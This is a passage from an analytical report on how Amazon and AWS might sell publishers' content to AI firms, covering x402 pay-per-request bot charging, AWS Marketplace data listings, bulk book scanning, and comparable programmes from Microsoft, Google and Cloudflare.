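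Publishers can limit the damage by selling their archive through the marketplace and keeping new articles for direct customers, or by selling access for grounding but not training rights. The Times has already separated Wirecutter from the rest of its content in this way. If many large publishers did the same, AWS would have well-known publishers in its catalogue but not necessarily their best material.

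Few publishers with a large direct deal would give it up for a listing. At 2 cents a fetch, AI firms would have to fetch Times articles a billion times a year, or about 2.7 million times a day, to match $20 million a year, the low end of Amazon's reported fee. This comparison favors the direct deal, because Amazon's fee also pays for training. But the fee is guaranteed for the length of the contract, while income from a listing would depend on how often AI firms fetched articles. A local newspaper with no direct deal has far less to lose by listing, and it has no Amazon fee that a low list price could undermine.

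Direct deals may not stay this attractive. AdExchanger warned that they could have "steep half-lives" when a publisher's value lies mostly in its library, since Amazon may have little reason to pay full price twice for the same archive. The analyst Brian Wieser told Digiday that short deals were probably worthwhile if all rights returned to the publisher afterwards, assuming that a model could "unlearn" the content. Publishers can't count on that. A publisher's bargaining power at renewal will depend more on what it has published since the first contract and on how often Amazon's products use that material.

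### Printed books

Amazon also gets text from printed books, which it can buy without a licence from the publisher. In *We Tracked a Shipment of Rare Books*, published by the technology site 404 Media on 17 August, Maiberg (2026) reported that Amazon was buying large quantities of books, scanning them for AI training and destroying them in the process.

The investigation began with booksellers who noticed an unusual rise in bulk orders. The buyers seemed to choose books at random and without regard to price, and the online marketplaces that handled the orders did not identify them. In July a bookseller received an order for about 1,000 books through one of these marketplaces, Biblio, and agreed to hide an Apple AirTag in one of them. Maiberg tracked the book as it went by air from California to Milwaukee, then to a distribution warehouse in Wisconsin, where it stayed about two weeks, and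 then by road to an Amazon warehouse in Las Vegas. Employees of a Las Vegas operation known as VGT3 said they cut the bindings off books to scan the pages faster.

An Amazon spokesperson told Maiberg that the company buys books "through commercial channels to help develop and improve the products and services" that its customers use. Amazon gave the same answer to the London newspaper City AM, which reported it in *Amazon says it buys books in bulk to 'improve products'*. Amazon thus confirmed the purchases but did not say whether the books are for AI training. The tracker is strong evidence that one order reached Amazon, and the employees' accounts are good evidence of the scanning. The purpose is less certain, although training is the most plausible reason to scan books in bulk and throw away the originals.

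Old books have some advantages as training data. Much of their text is not available online, and anything printed before 2022 is very unlikely to contain AI-generated writing, which can make a model worse if developers train on too much of it. Other AI companies are also seeking old books, according to Fortune's *This Dutch bookseller thought a request for 3,000 copies was spam* (2026).

Cost helps explain the appeal of buying second-hand books to scan. HarperCollins has charged $5,000 a title for training licences, and at that rate 1,000 books would cost $5 million. Even at $100 a copy, 1,000 second-hand books would cost $100,000 before shipping and scanning. Publishers and authors get nothing from those resales. A licence has advantages, including clean digital files and less legal risk, but publishers would have to persuade buyers that they are worth many times the price of a used book.

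Amazon's purchases are therefore a bad sign for anyone hoping to sell older books for training through the reported marketplace, because Amazon and other AI firms can buy second-hand copies instead. The purchases matter much less to newspapers selling access for grounding, because AI firms can't buy new reporting second-hand.

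## What AWS has on sale for publishers and data owners

Publishers can already sell content through AWS in two ways. AWS Marketplace, its online store, sells data as well as software, and AI traffic monetization lets a website charge AI bots for each request. AWS has published instructions for both, which makes them firmer evidence of what the company can do than the February slides, but they are weaker evidence of demand because a publisher can set a price that no one will pay.

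### Selling data through AWS Marketplace

To sell data in AWS Marketplace, a company registers as a seller, passes a review and lists a product with a description, a price and a licence. AWS sorts these products by industry, including media. AWS Data Exchange, which opened in November 2019, delivers many of them. The seller uploads files, such as an archive of articles labelled by date and subject, and each subscriber can copy them into its own AWS storage. Some sellers instead offer an API, which lets a customer's software request only the items it needs.

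Sellers choose their licence terms, so a publisher could allow grounding but not training. It could also make a private offer, which gives one customer its own price and terms. Suppose a medical publisher lists its archive at $40,000 a year for grounding, and an AI developer wants training rights as well. The two could agree on $300,000 and complete the purchase in the store. They would still have to negotiate directly, but AWS would handle the billing.

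AWS keeps a percentage of sales as a listing fee. *AWS Marketplace Lowers Partner Fees In 'Game-Changer' Channel Move* (Haranas, 2026) reported in October that AWS had cut the fee from 2.5% to 0.5% on private offers for professional services, such as consulting. Jay Modh, who runs the consultancy Intuitive.AI, told Haranas that AWS would make up the money through heavier use of its cloud. The cut doesn't cover data, but it shows that AWS will give up commission when it expects to gain elsewhere, and AWS could do the same for licensed journalism.

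AWS executive Ruba Borno told Haranas that hundreds of thousands of customers buy through the store and that 13 sellers have each passed $1 billion in sales. However, the sellers named in the article, such as Salesforce and CrowdStrike, offer software or services, and their customers won't necessarily want a newspaper archive.

In November 2026 AWS added a category called "data as a service". *AWS Marketplace adds AI buying tools & data category* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports that sellers in this category can deliver data in real time through their own APIs. That suits news better than copying files does, because the publisher keeps the articles on its own servers, adds new ones as they come out and can cut off a customer whose subscription ends.

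Few news or reference publishers are publicly named as suppliers for these products. Reuters was among the first sellers on AWS Data Exchange in 2019, three years before ChatGPT came out. IMDb, the film and television database, backed the new category in November, and its chief executive, Nikki Santoro, spoke of growing demand for "trusted entertainment data". But Amazon owns IMDb, so its support is poor evidence that independent publishers want to sell through AWS. The other supplier Lagonsin quotes is Uber AI Solutions, which sells street images, dashcam video and audio. Shao gives the example of an AI agent that looks up a startup's funding in Crunchbase, a business database, before an investment. No newspaper or magazine is among the suppliers in either account of the new category.

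### Purchases by AI agents

The November update also lets AI agents buy selected products themselves using x402, an open protocol that lets a program automatically pay the price a server quotes. It is named after the web status code 402, which means "Payment Required". As SiliconANGLE (2026) explains, a paid service answers an agent's request with this code and instructions for paying. The agent pays, receives proof of purchase and uses it to access the service.

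A developer connects an agent to the AWS Marketplace catalogue through AgentCore, the part of Bedrock for running agents, and sets a spending limit. The agent can then find and buy products, and the charges appear in dollars on the company's usual AWS bill. AWS logs every purchase so that the company can check what its agents bought. Sellers have to add AWS's x402 software to their products before agents can buy them.

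Lagonsin and Haranas both list content among the things agents can buy this way, alongside software, APIs and data. A publisher could therefore probably sell individual articles to agents through AWS Marketplace today, if AWS approved the listing. If an investment firm gave its research agent $50 for a report on the copper market, the agent could buy 100 trade-press articles at 50 cents each from publishers the firm had never dealt with.

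Matt Yanchyshyn, who heads AWS Marketplace, told Shao that a company can require human approval for every purchase or let its agents buy certain kinds of product on their own. The store's chat-based checkout still asks a person to confirm each purchase. Bill Fitzgerald of the compliance company Vanta expects agents to take over small, frequent purchases while people stay involved in deals worth millions. If he is right, agents could buy single articles without approval, but a person would still have to sign a licence for a large archive.

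AWS has also seen more customers adopt data sources and APIs and make them available to their teams, according to Albertson. This is only weak evidence that businesses want journalism, because the observation covers all kinds of data and AWS co-produced the series in which Albertson's article appeared.

### How AI traffic monetization charges a bot

AI traffic monetization works on a publisher's own website, without a store. It is part of AWS WAF, a web application firewall, which is software that filters requests to a site. Customers could already use the firewall to see, slow down or block bots, and since 15 June 2026 they have also been able to charge them.

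AWS justifies the feature by arguing that search engines copy pages but send readers back to the site, while AI bots use the same pages to write answers and send back few readers or none. The publisher pays to serve the bots' requests and gets no advertising views or subscriptions in return. AWS claims that AI bots account for more than half of web traffic for many content providers and that AI crawlers are growing by more than 300% a year. It doesn't explain how it measured this or how many providers it means by "many", and alarming figures help it sell the feature to publishers.

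Consider an AI agent that wants an article from a trade magazine that charges half a cent a page. Based on AWS's *How AI traffic monetization works*, the sale has eight steps:

1. The agent requests the article. The request goes to CloudFront, AWS's delivery network, which keeps copies of websites' pages on servers around the world.
2. The firewall compares the request with the magazine's rules, in the order of priority that the magazine has set, and finds one that requires this kind of bot to pay.
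3. The firewall withholds the article and sends an HTTP 402 reply. It states the price, the payment networks that the magazine accepts, the address of the magazine's digital wallet, the payment method and a time limit.
4. The agent's software signs a payment authorisation with the private key to its own wallet, then repeats the request with the authorisation attached.
5. The firewall verifies that the authorisation is valid and that the agent has enough money. If either check fails, the agent gets another 402 reply.
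6. The firewall lets the request through and CloudFront fetches the article.
7. A service run by the cryptocurrency company Coinbase settles the payment by moving half a cent to the magazine's wallet.
8. The agent receives the article and a confirmation of payment.

Because of this order, the magazine doesn't hand over the article until it has the money, and the agent doesn't pay if the page is missing or the server fails. Each authorisation works only once. But an agent that loses its connection can retry for up to 15 minutes without paying again if its software uses the right x402 extension.

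AWS's *Pricing configuration* warns that payment adds several seconds to a request. A crawler collecting training data can wait that long, but someone who has just asked a chatbot a question may not want to. The delay therefore most affects grounding, the use best suited to a charge per request. An AI firm might avoid the delay by paying for popular articles in advance and storing them, but the publisher would then make fewer sales.

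### Deciding which bots pay

The firewall recognises more than 650 types of AI bot and agent, including OpenAI's GPTBot, and sorts them into two groups. AWS calls a bot verified if it proves its identity with a cryptographic signature, or if it comes from internet addresses that its operator has documented and identifies itself in the expected way. An unverified bot looks like a known bot from its name, behaviour or address, but the firewall can't confirm who runs it. A publisher can choose one of six actions for each group:

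| Action | What the firewall does | Possible use |
|---|---|---|
| Monetize | Sends a price and withholds the page until the bot pays | Assistants that fetch articles to answer questions |
| Allow | Gives free access | Search crawlers that send readers |
| Block | Refuses access | Training crawlers |
| Count | Gives free access and records the request | Measuring demand before setting prices |
| CAPTCHA | Sets a puzzle meant for humans | Visitors who may be people |
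| Challenge | Silently checks that the visitor is using a browser | Suspected bots |

The order of the rules matters because the firewall stops checking rules once a request matches a Monetize rule. If a publisher puts a rule charging all bots above the one that lets search crawlers in for free, the firewall will try to charge search crawlers too. They may leave, and the site could disappear from search results.

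Publishers can also vary the price by bot or by part of the site. They set a base price of at least a tenth of a cent, then apply multipliers. If the base price is half a cent and the multiplier for unverified bots is three, an unverified bot pays 1.5 cents. AWS suggests charging less to verified AI search crawlers that bring in readers, charging more to unknown bots, and either blocking training crawlers or charging them a premium. Higher prices for unverified bots give operators a reason to identify themselves, but also a reason to disguise their bots as human readers, who pay nothing.

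AWS acknowledges that its firewall classifies bots by probability and won't identify every one correctly. If the firewall mistakes a person for a bot, the person sees an error instead of the article, because ordinary browsers can't make x402 payments. AWS therefore advises publishers to charge only traffic that it has already labelled as automated. This protects readers, but bots that the firewall fails to label can access the content without paying.

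### Payment in digital dollars

Bots pay in USDC, a digital currency designed to be worth one US dollar. The money goes straight to the publisher's wallet on the Base or Solana blockchain. According to AWS's *Payment networks and settlement*, AWS never handles the funds, and the publisher has to accept Coinbase's terms of service. A newspaper that has never held cryptocurrency would need a wallet, someone responsible for its keys and a way to record thousands of tiny payments in its accounts.

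Stripe, the payments company, said at the launch that publishers would soon be able to receive the money in their bank accounts instead, and AWS described the Stripe connection as "coming soon". By early December 2026, almost six months later, neither company had announced that the connection was ready. The delay matters most to small publishers, which are the least likely to have staff who can manage a digital wallet.

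AWS takes no commission on these payments. It earns money from the firewall's standard charges, which the publisher pays whether or not any bot buys anything. The feature works only on sites that use CloudFront, so a publisher with another delivery network would have to switch to AWS. Gaining those customers could be worth more to AWS than a small share of each half-cent sale. Many publishers would not need to switch. *Coinbase, AWS enable publishers on CloudFront and WAF to charge AI agents* (The Block, 2026) cites AWS's own estimate, from the launch announcement, that its infrastructure powers about a quarter of the internet. Publishers on Cloudflare's network may get a similar x402 tool. *Announcing the Monetization Gateway* (Lohe, 2026) opened a waiting list for it in July.

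The Block also reported that the service supports subscriptions and batches of small payments. The set-up instructions in AWS's *Getting started with AI traffic monetization* cover only a price per request, so a publisher following them could not offer an AI firm unlimited access for a monthly fee. The publisher could agree on a monthly fee separately and then let that firm's bots in without charging them per request.

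### What the payment allows a bot to do

When AWS announced the feature, it said that the 402 reply to a bot would include licence terms. But *Communicating license terms to AI agents*, in AWS's developer guide, explains that the feature communicates only a price, so publishers have to state separately what the bot may do with the article.

AWS recommends that publishers state their terms with Really Simple Licensing (RSL), an open standard for writing licences that software can read. A publisher can link to its RSL licence from robots.txt (the file where websites post instructions for bots), the HTTP header sent with each page, the page's HTML, or its news feed. CloudFront can add the link to an article's header but not to the 402 reply, so a bot that relies on the header would see the terms only after paying. Putting the link in robots.txt avoids this problem, as long as the bot reads the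 file.

An RSL licence could permit grounding and forbid training, but the firewall can't enforce that once it has delivered the page. The bot's owner then has a copy and could add it to a training dataset. Blocking training crawlers helps if an AI firm uses different bots for training and grounding and keeps their data separate. Otherwise the publisher would have to discover the misuse and rely on its licence or copyright law.

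A per-page price may also be far too low for training. At half a cent a page, an AI firm could copy an archive of 100,000 articles for $500, a tenth of what HarperCollins has charged for training on one book. To earn $50,000 from the archive, the publisher would have to charge 50 cents a page, which few AI firms would pay to answer one user's question. A publisher using AI traffic monetization would therefore do better to block training crawlers and sell training rights separately.

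### What a publisher could earn

Suppose AI bots make one million requests a month to a publisher's site, the price is half a cent, and 2% of the requests lead to payment. The other bots leave when they see the price. The publisher's monthly income is:

1,000,000 × 0.02 × $0.005 = $100

The result depends heavily on the assumed share of requests that lead to payment, and there is no good public evidence for any particular figure. The table shows the monthly income from the same million requests at other prices and shares:

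| Price per request | 2% pay | 10% pay | 50% pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0.001 | $20 | $100 | $500 |
| $0.005 | $100 | $500 | $2,500 |
| $0.02 | $400 | $2,000 | $10,000 |

A higher price would probably reduce the share, so a publisher can't assume that quadrupling the price will quadruple its income. At the low end of the table, the firewall's charges could take a noticeable part of that income, but the publisher would also save the cost of delivering pages to bots that refused to pay.

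At half a cent per request, a site would need four billion paid bot requests a year, or about 127 every second, to earn $20 million a year, the low end of what Amazon reportedly pays The New York Times. If only 2% of requests led to payment, the site would need 200 billion bot requests a year. AWS warns that it may slow very high volumes of payment traffic, but it doesn't say at what level.

The most detailed public account of the feature in use is *I Tried Returning 402 Payment Required with AWS WAF Monetize* (2026), from Classmethod, a Japanese cloud consultancy that runs a large technical blog. In it, a Classmethod engineer describes applying the feature on 16 June, the day after the launch. Three internet addresses belonging to a well-known software company had together been making about 870,000 requests a day. The requests were labelled as coming from an outdated version of the Chrome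 browser, but their steady volume and identical technical traits suggested a bot. The engineer set a price of one cent, which applied whenever one of the addresses made more than 100 requests in a minute.

The firewall sent the 402 replies as intended, but the trial produced no income because Classmethod ran it in test mode, which uses no real money. At a cent per request, the bot would have owed about $8,700 a day. Its operator would probably stop the bot rather than pay that much, and a publisher may want that outcome. The engineer planned to switch to real payments if the bot tried to pay, and to block it if it neither paid nor stopped.

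Classmethod's experience also weakens AWS's argument about the cost of serving bots. The engineer waited 18 days before acting because CloudFront was answering most of the requests from stored copies, with little extra load on the blog's own servers. Around 15 million requests caused no noticeable slowdown. Sites whose pages change constantly or are built for each visitor might suffer more.

No publisher had publicly reported income from AI traffic monetization by early December 2026, and AWS had not released revenue figures. Data on x402 give some sense of scale. At about the time AWS started letting agents pay with x402, The Paypers put its total since launch at more than 169 million payments, from 590,000 buyers to 100,000 sellers. That is an average of 1,690 payments per seller, which at half a cent each would earn a seller $8.45. But the total covers every kind of x402 sale, and a few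 sellers may have most of the business.

AgentCore payments, which AWS introduced in preview in *Agents that transact* (2026), may enable more bots to pay. It gives agents a digital wallet and handles 402 replies for them. AWS's software enforces the spending limit, so the company running an agent doesn't have to trust the agent to stay within budget. This could make AWS's own customers the first regular buyers of articles on sites that use AI traffic monetization. But agents elsewhere may pay differently. TechInformed points out that Google, Visa and Stripe have their own protocols for agents' purchases and that no single approach has won. A publisher that accepts only x402 can't sell to an agent that doesn't support it.

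### How close AWS is to the reported marketplace

AI traffic monetization lacks much of what people usually expect from a marketplace. Each publisher sells its own pages, one request at a time, and a buyer can accept the price or leave. AWS provides no shared catalogue for the feature and no way to negotiate. AWS Marketplace has both, as well as a single bill, so its data category is the closer match to what The Information described:

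| | Data in AWS Marketplace | AI traffic monetization | Reported marketplace |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the buyer gets | A dataset or access to an API | One page or file per request | Publishers' content, in an unknown form |
| How the buyer finds it | Shared catalogue | By requesting a page | Unknown |
| Terms | Seller's licence, with private offers | Publisher's price; any licence is separate | Unknown |
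| Payment | Usually dollars, on the AWS bill | USDC, to the publisher's wallet | Unknown |
| AWS's commission | Listing fee | None | Unknown |

Publishers can partly make up for the missing catalogue. The Block reported that those using AI traffic monetization can list their pages in the x402 Bazaar, an open registry of services that accept x402. AWS has connected the Bazaar to AgentCore, so agents can search more than 10,000 entries and pay for them. An agent could therefore find an article in the Bazaar, pay for it through AgentCore and receive it from CloudFront. It would need to find out separately what it was allowed to do with the article.

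AWS thus has most of the technology that a content marketplace would need, including a catalogue, billing, access control and automated payment. It would still have to recruit publishers and negotiate a standard licence that suits both them and AI firms. AWS has released nothing that shows how far it has got with either task.

AWS has not publicly connected these products with the reported marketplace. Its launch post and developer guide for AI traffic monetization don't mention such a plan, and neither do the accounts from Stripe and The Block. The coverage of the new data category in November doesn't refer to the February report either.

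## How similar marketplaces have worked in practice

Microsoft's Publisher Content Marketplace is the closest equivalent to Amazon's reported marketplace, because a large cloud company runs it and other AI firms can buy through it. Microsoft began recruiting publishers and drafting a standard licence about six months before the report on Amazon's plan appeared. Google and Cloudflare are also useful comparisons, although Google is the only buyer in its programme and Cloudflare began by charging for each page a bot fetches.

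### Microsoft's Publisher Content Marketplace

Publishers in Microsoft's marketplace set their own licensing and usage terms. AI firms then look for content and license it for "specific grounding scenarios", according to Microsoft's announcement of 3 February 2026. The announcement does not mention training. Publishers keep ownership of their work and receive reports on how AI products have used it.

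Seven publishers helped Microsoft design its marketplace: the Associated Press, Business Insider, Condé Nast, Hearst Magazines, People Inc., USA Today Co. and Vox Media. They advised on pricing, governance and the licence. Publishers Weekly noted that none of them were book publishers, perhaps because grounding relies more on current articles than on books.

Kolar described the work behind the launch in Digiday's *Nikhil Kolar, vp Microsoft AI scales its ‘click-to-sign’ publisher AI content marketplace*. The first step was to get articles into the system in a form publishers were entitled to sell. A magazine may own the text of an article but only license the photograph beside it, so it needs a way to remove the photograph. Microsoft also built a channel for sending usage data to publishers.

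The contract has taken longer. Microsoft wants one that a publisher can accept with a click, as on its news portal MSN, where it once negotiated every contract and now has 18,000 brands on standard terms. But the standard contract was still unfinished after six months, when Kolar spoke to Digiday, and Microsoft had negotiated separately with each publisher in the pilot, which a marketplace is supposed to make unnecessary.

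Publishers that already have direct deals can use the marketplace to deliver content under them, an option Kolar calls "bring-your-own-license". This gives large publishers a reason to connect their systems even if they sell nothing new. People Inc. has both a pay-per-use arrangement with Microsoft and a lump-sum agreement with OpenAI. Its chief executive, Neil Vogel, called the first "a la carte" and the second "all you can eat", as Digiday's *People Inc. strikes Microsoft AI licensing deal* reported in November 2025.

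Microsoft says it wants AI firms to pay for "demonstrated value". Kolar's example of low value is a sports score, which an AI firm can get almost anywhere. A source with no substitute that helps someone make an expensive decision is worth much more. According to Digiday's *WTF is pay per ‘demonstrated’ value in AI content licensing?*, publishers set a minimum price and buyers decide whether the content is worth it. Timing also matters. One publishing executive told Digiday that AI agents try hardest to get the company's big annual feature in the first 24 hours, when it could command a good price.

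Buyers could not predict their bills if every article and every use were priced separately, so Kolar expects to simplify the system. It is also unclear who will judge the content's value. Digiday suggests that if value is measured by how often AI products cite a publisher, most of the money could go to brands that are already prominent in AI answers.

### Yahoo and the price per thousand uses

Microsoft was the first customer of its own marketplace, using licensed articles to ground some answers in the consumer and business versions of Copilot before inviting other buyers. Yahoo was the next customer. In January 2026 it had launched Scout, an AI search engine and chatbot that cites publishers' articles in its answers.

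Yahoo was an easy buyer for Microsoft to recruit. It also sells its own content through Microsoft's marketplace, and it built Scout with Microsoft's grounding software, as Digiday reported. Recruiting an AI firm with no existing ties to Microsoft would have been better evidence of demand for the marketplace. Yahoo also may not have been close to buying content in February. Microsoft said only that it was "beginning to onboard" the company, and Kolar said that Yahoo "may be a demand partner".

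Yahoo pays a price per thousand, known in advertising as a CPM, and publishers receive a share of what it pays. This comes from one unnamed source, whom Digiday described as familiar with Yahoo's role. The source did not give the price or the publishers' share, or say whether a "use" means fetching an article, citing it or showing it to a reader.

Suppose Yahoo pays $8 per thousand uses and Microsoft keeps a quarter. The publisher would get $6 per thousand, or 0.6 cents per use. If every article has the same price, an investigation earns no more per use than a football result, which is hard to reconcile with paying for demonstrated value. Microsoft could address this by charging different rates for different content.

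The size of Microsoft's own demand gives some idea of what such a price could bring in. In April 2026 businesses were paying for 20 million seats of Microsoft 365 Copilot, the version for office software, according to Directions on Microsoft (2026). If each seat led to one paid use on each of 250 working days, at the same invented price of $8 per thousand:

- 20 million seats × 250 days = 5 billion uses a year
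- 5 billion uses × $8 ÷ 1,000 = $40 million a year

All the publishers together would then earn less than the $50 million a year that OpenAI reportedly pays News Corp. Microsoft could easily afford more. Copilot's list price is $30 a seat per month, and even with a 40% discount for every customer, the seats would bring in about $4.3 billion a year. Publishers' income would depend much more on how often Copilot used their articles, and many office tasks, such as summarising a meeting, don't require them.

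The marketplace has grown since February, when Microsoft had already begun talking to European publishers. Kolar thought their contracts might need different terms. By April more publishers, brands and partners were joining, according to Axios' *Microsoft wants to build the infrastructure behind the AI internet* (2026). Microsoft was also working on standards for the information that AI products may use without paying, such as the time of sunset. These standards matter a great deal to publishers, because much news reporting consists of facts that an AI product can restate in its own words.

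More sellers would not by themselves raise anyone's income. With the same few buyers, they would mostly compete for the same money.

### Google's pay-per-value programme

Google pays some websites when their pages help its AI products write an answer. The products are its chatbot, Gemini, and two search features: AI Overviews, which puts a summary above the results, and AI Mode, which answers in a conversation. In April, Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Search Console Testing AI Contribution Report* (2026) reported the first public sign of the scheme, a mention of an "AI contribution pilot" in Google's help pages.

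*Google rolls out pay-per-value AI licensing program to publishers* (Davies and Guaglione, September 2026) gives a fuller account. Publishers join through Search Console, Google's tool for website owners, which then shows them their monthly earnings. They can leave at any time.

Google pays for a page used in an AI answer only if the page contributes "significantly" while the model is writing the answer. It pays nothing for a page that only confirms a fact, or for a link added afterwards (Rijo, 2026, *Google pays about 100 publishers for AI answers, some under $1,000*, citing Google's help pages). A publisher's article could therefore be linked in an answer without earning anything. Google decides which contributions count and has not given participants a formula.

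About 100 publishers were receiving payments by late September, according to The Information's *Google Is Paying About 100 Digital Publishers for AI Overviews*. Rijo relays the amounts that people familiar with the programme and some of the recipients gave:

| Participant | Reported payment |
|---|---|
| One early participant | More than $1 million a year |
| One later participant | About $50,000 to $60,000 so far |
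| Several smaller sites | Less than $1,000 over several months |

For several small and midsize sites, Google's payments came to less than 0.1% of advertising revenue. The participant earning more than $1 million gets a larger share of its revenue from the programme, although some coverage treated 0.1% as the average for all participants. Sites with loyal readers on niche subjects such as anime and gaming tend to do better. Several large publishers have refused to join, hoping to push Google into a better offer.

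Critics told Digiday that the programme looked more like a "legal fig leaf" than a meaningful payout, because Google could cite it as proof that it pays publishers while paying most of them very little. Google replied that it was running an early-stage pilot to work out how to pay for good content, and that publishers also get traffic and free tools from it. That is a fair answer to the complaint about small payments, but it doesn't explain why Google keeps the calculation secret. Slashdot's *Google Reportedly Tests Paying Publishers For AI Search Results* (2026) reproduces a Digiday passage in which one executive in the programme wished that Google were more transparent but hoped it was setting a precedent for paying publishers directly.

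Google's voluntary pilot, which now pays some sites for the use of their journalism in AI Overviews, may matter more as a precedent than for the money. Google had earlier told British lawmakers that it would pay for access to content but not for training, and it would not accept that it should pay for using journalism in AI Overviews, according to Digiday's *Google has drawn its AI payment lines*. The pilot doesn't commit Google to continuing the payments, and the critics' suspicion is reasonable as long as Google alone decides what a contribution is worth.

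Google also has a separate licensing programme for news. In October it acknowledged paying participating publications for the delivery and use of their content to develop AI features, according to MediaPost's *Google Pays News Publishers For Content, Expands AI Pilot* (2026). In June an unnamed source told The Information that Google wanted broad rights over the content of publishers that joined a pilot of AI-written article overviews, PYMNTS's *Google Tells News Publishers to Share Content for AI Training* reported.

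### Cloudflare's charging tools and Human Native

Cloudflare's Pay Per Crawl, launched in July 2025, charges an AI firm each time its bot fetches a page. According to PPC Land, the bot signals that it is willing to pay, and Cloudflare records the request, adds up the charges and bills the firm. Cloudflare then pays the publisher. The minimum price is a tenth of a cent, the same as for AWS's AI traffic monetization, but unlike AWS, Cloudflare handles the money itself.

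Publishers using Cloudflare's Pay Per Crawl can check the bill against their own server logs, according to a guide by the advertising-software organisation Prebid, summarised in November in *Prebid maps 4 AI payment models for publishers, from $0.001 a page* (Rijo, 2026). They cannot do this with Google's or Microsoft's system. In November, more than a year after its launch, Pay Per Crawl was still in a closed test, and Cloudflare had not published its commission or named any AI firm whose bots were paying. A million fetches at the minimum price would earn a publisher $1,000 before commission.

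Cloudflare now considers the fetch a poor unit for charging AI firms. Its employee Matthew Conroy points out in *Making AI search smarter* that an AI firm may fetch a page once and cite it in thousands of answers, or fetch it repeatedly and never use it. More than half of the fetches by well-behaved bots are for pages that haven't changed since the last visit. Cloudflare is researching ways to help bots skip those visits, which would save everyone computing costs but reduce the income of publishers that charge by the fetch.

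About a year after the launch, Cloudflare therefore began turning Pay Per Crawl into Pay Per Use, which it is trying with two AI search companies. Ceramic.ai pays publishers that have opted in whenever their content appears in its search results, and they can see which queries led to it, which passage appeared and how highly it ranked. You.com lets agents buy individual pieces of premium content as they need them. Conroy calls the work an experiment and gives no payout figures. Both companies are far smaller than Google or Microsoft, so the trials can test the payment method but are unlikely to earn publishers much money.

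Cloudflare also bought Human Native, a British data marketplace founded in 2024, for an undisclosed price. Cloudflare (2026) says the deal should make it easier for AI developers to find content and for publishers to prepare it for them. Human Native helps rights holders price their material and offer it to firms that build and train AI systems (SiliconANGLE, *Cloudflare buys Human Native to strengthen licensed data access for AI developers*, 2026). This gives Cloudflare a way to sell whole collections for training, a use poorly suited to per-fetch charges.

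Blocking bots may do more than any of these tools to make AI firms pay. According to The Sociable, Cloudflare was due to start blocking training crawlers and AI agents by default on 15 September 2026, on new websites' pages with advertising. The default also covers bots that collect pages for both search and training, including those of Google and Microsoft. Many site owners may let these bots in, because they still depend on search engines for readers.

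The programmes differ in who pays and in what the publisher can verify:

| Programme | Who pays | Unit | Who measures use | Payments disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's marketplace | Microsoft, for Copilot; Yahoo, for Scout | Unsettled; reportedly a thousand uses for Yahoo | Microsoft | No amounts at launch |
| Google's AI contribution pilot | Google | A significant contribution to an answer | Google | Less than $1,000 to more than $1 million, from press reports |
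| Cloudflare's Pay Per Crawl | AI firms whose bots agree to pay | One fetch | Cloudflare, with publishers' logs as a check | Minimum price only |
| Cloudflare's trial with Ceramic.ai | Ceramic.ai | An appearance in search results | Probably Ceramic.ai | No amounts at announcement |

### Which Amazon products could provide the first demand

Microsoft and Google didn't have to wait for outside buyers because their own AI products could use the content. Google had by far the larger audience. AI Overviews had more than 2.5 billion monthly users in June 2026 and AI Mode had more than a billion, according to Google's *New opportunities, control and insights for website owners*. Amazon could start the same way, with Alexa for Shopping, Quick or its Nova models.

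Alexa for Shopping probably has the most users of the three, but Amazon already licenses content for it from Hearst, Condé Nast and others. Moving those contracts into a marketplace, as Microsoft's bring-your-own-licence option allows, would test the technology without paying publishers anything extra. Any new money would have to go to publishers that Amazon has not yet signed. Specialist sites are the best candidates, given how anime and gaming sites have done in Google's pilot. Readers of those sites buy consoles, figurines and other things Amazon sells.

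Amazon would also be able to measure an article's value in this product more easily than Microsoft. Microsoft has to infer value from clicks, citations and whether a session went well, while Amazon can see whether a shopper bought the camera that an answer recommended. It could pay the reviewer whose article shaped the answer a share of the sale, much as it pays referral fees now. That would suit product reviews but not political reporting, which leads to very few purchases.

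Quick is Amazon's closest equivalent to Microsoft 365 Copilot. Businesses might value licensed trade journals or financial news in their research reports, but Quick is fairly new and may not yet have enough users to provide publishers with much income. Amazon could also buy content for its Nova models, but training on it would require broader rights than Microsoft's marketplace advertises.

AWS may have an advantage in finding outside buyers because many companies already use Bedrock, and AWS could add licensed articles to the tools they have. Yahoo was likewise already using Microsoft's software when it joined Microsoft's marketplace. Microsoft's experience suggests that signing up publishers would be slower than finding buyers, even for a company with existing contacts. Amazon might do better with book publishers, which already sell through its store and were not among the publishers that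 helped design Microsoft's marketplace.

Google's payments are a poor guide to what Amazon's buyers would pay, because Google sets the amounts alone. Sellers in a marketplace like Microsoft's can refuse a low price, though they could end up with no sales. Amazon's marketplace is more likely to repeat the uneven distribution of Google's payments, because any system that pays by use will favour publishers whose subjects come up often and whose articles are hard to replace.

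Amazon would be well placed to count how often articles were used when a customer relied on Bedrock's own grounding tools, and it could give publishers more detailed figures than Google does. If an AI firm instead copied the articles into its own system, AWS would see the delivery but not the answers, so it would have to rely on the buyer's count or charge for the copy.

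## Whether AI firms need premium content and will pay for it

A content marketplace needs AI firms that benefit from publishers' text and can't get the same benefit more cheaply elsewhere. Researchers have measured gains from training on news, mostly in small languages, but there is very little public evidence on gains from grounding. Even a firm that values an article highly may take it without paying.

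### Microsoft's tests of Copilot

Microsoft made the best-known claim for premium content when it announced its marketplace in February 2026. It wrote that its own tests with Copilot showed that such content "meaningfully improves response quality". It didn't define quality or publish a figure. On the tests' design, it said only that it grounded certain responses in licensed content and ran experiments before expanding.

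Kolar told Digiday that with premium content, Microsoft saw a "marked improvement" in measures including session success, clicks and citations. Session success presumably means that users got what they came for. Kolar didn't say how large the improvement was, how many sessions Microsoft compared or what Copilot used without premium content. If Copilot had no good source on the subject, almost any relevant article would have helped, including a free one. To justify a price, Microsoft would have to show that licensed articles improve results more than free ones on the same questions.

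The three measures are also not equally useful. Citations will probably rise whenever Copilot has more sources to cite, even if the answers are no better. More clicks could mean that users trusted the source, or that the answer left something out. Session success is the most useful measure, but its meaning depends on how Microsoft scores a session.

Microsoft runs the marketplace and needs to attract buyers, so it has an interest in a good result. It is also a buyer, which gives it some reason to find out whether the content is worth the money. James Smith, co-founder of Human Native, told Digiday that its clients had seen similar improvements, but Human Native sells data, so it has a similar interest.

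### What publishers' text adds in training

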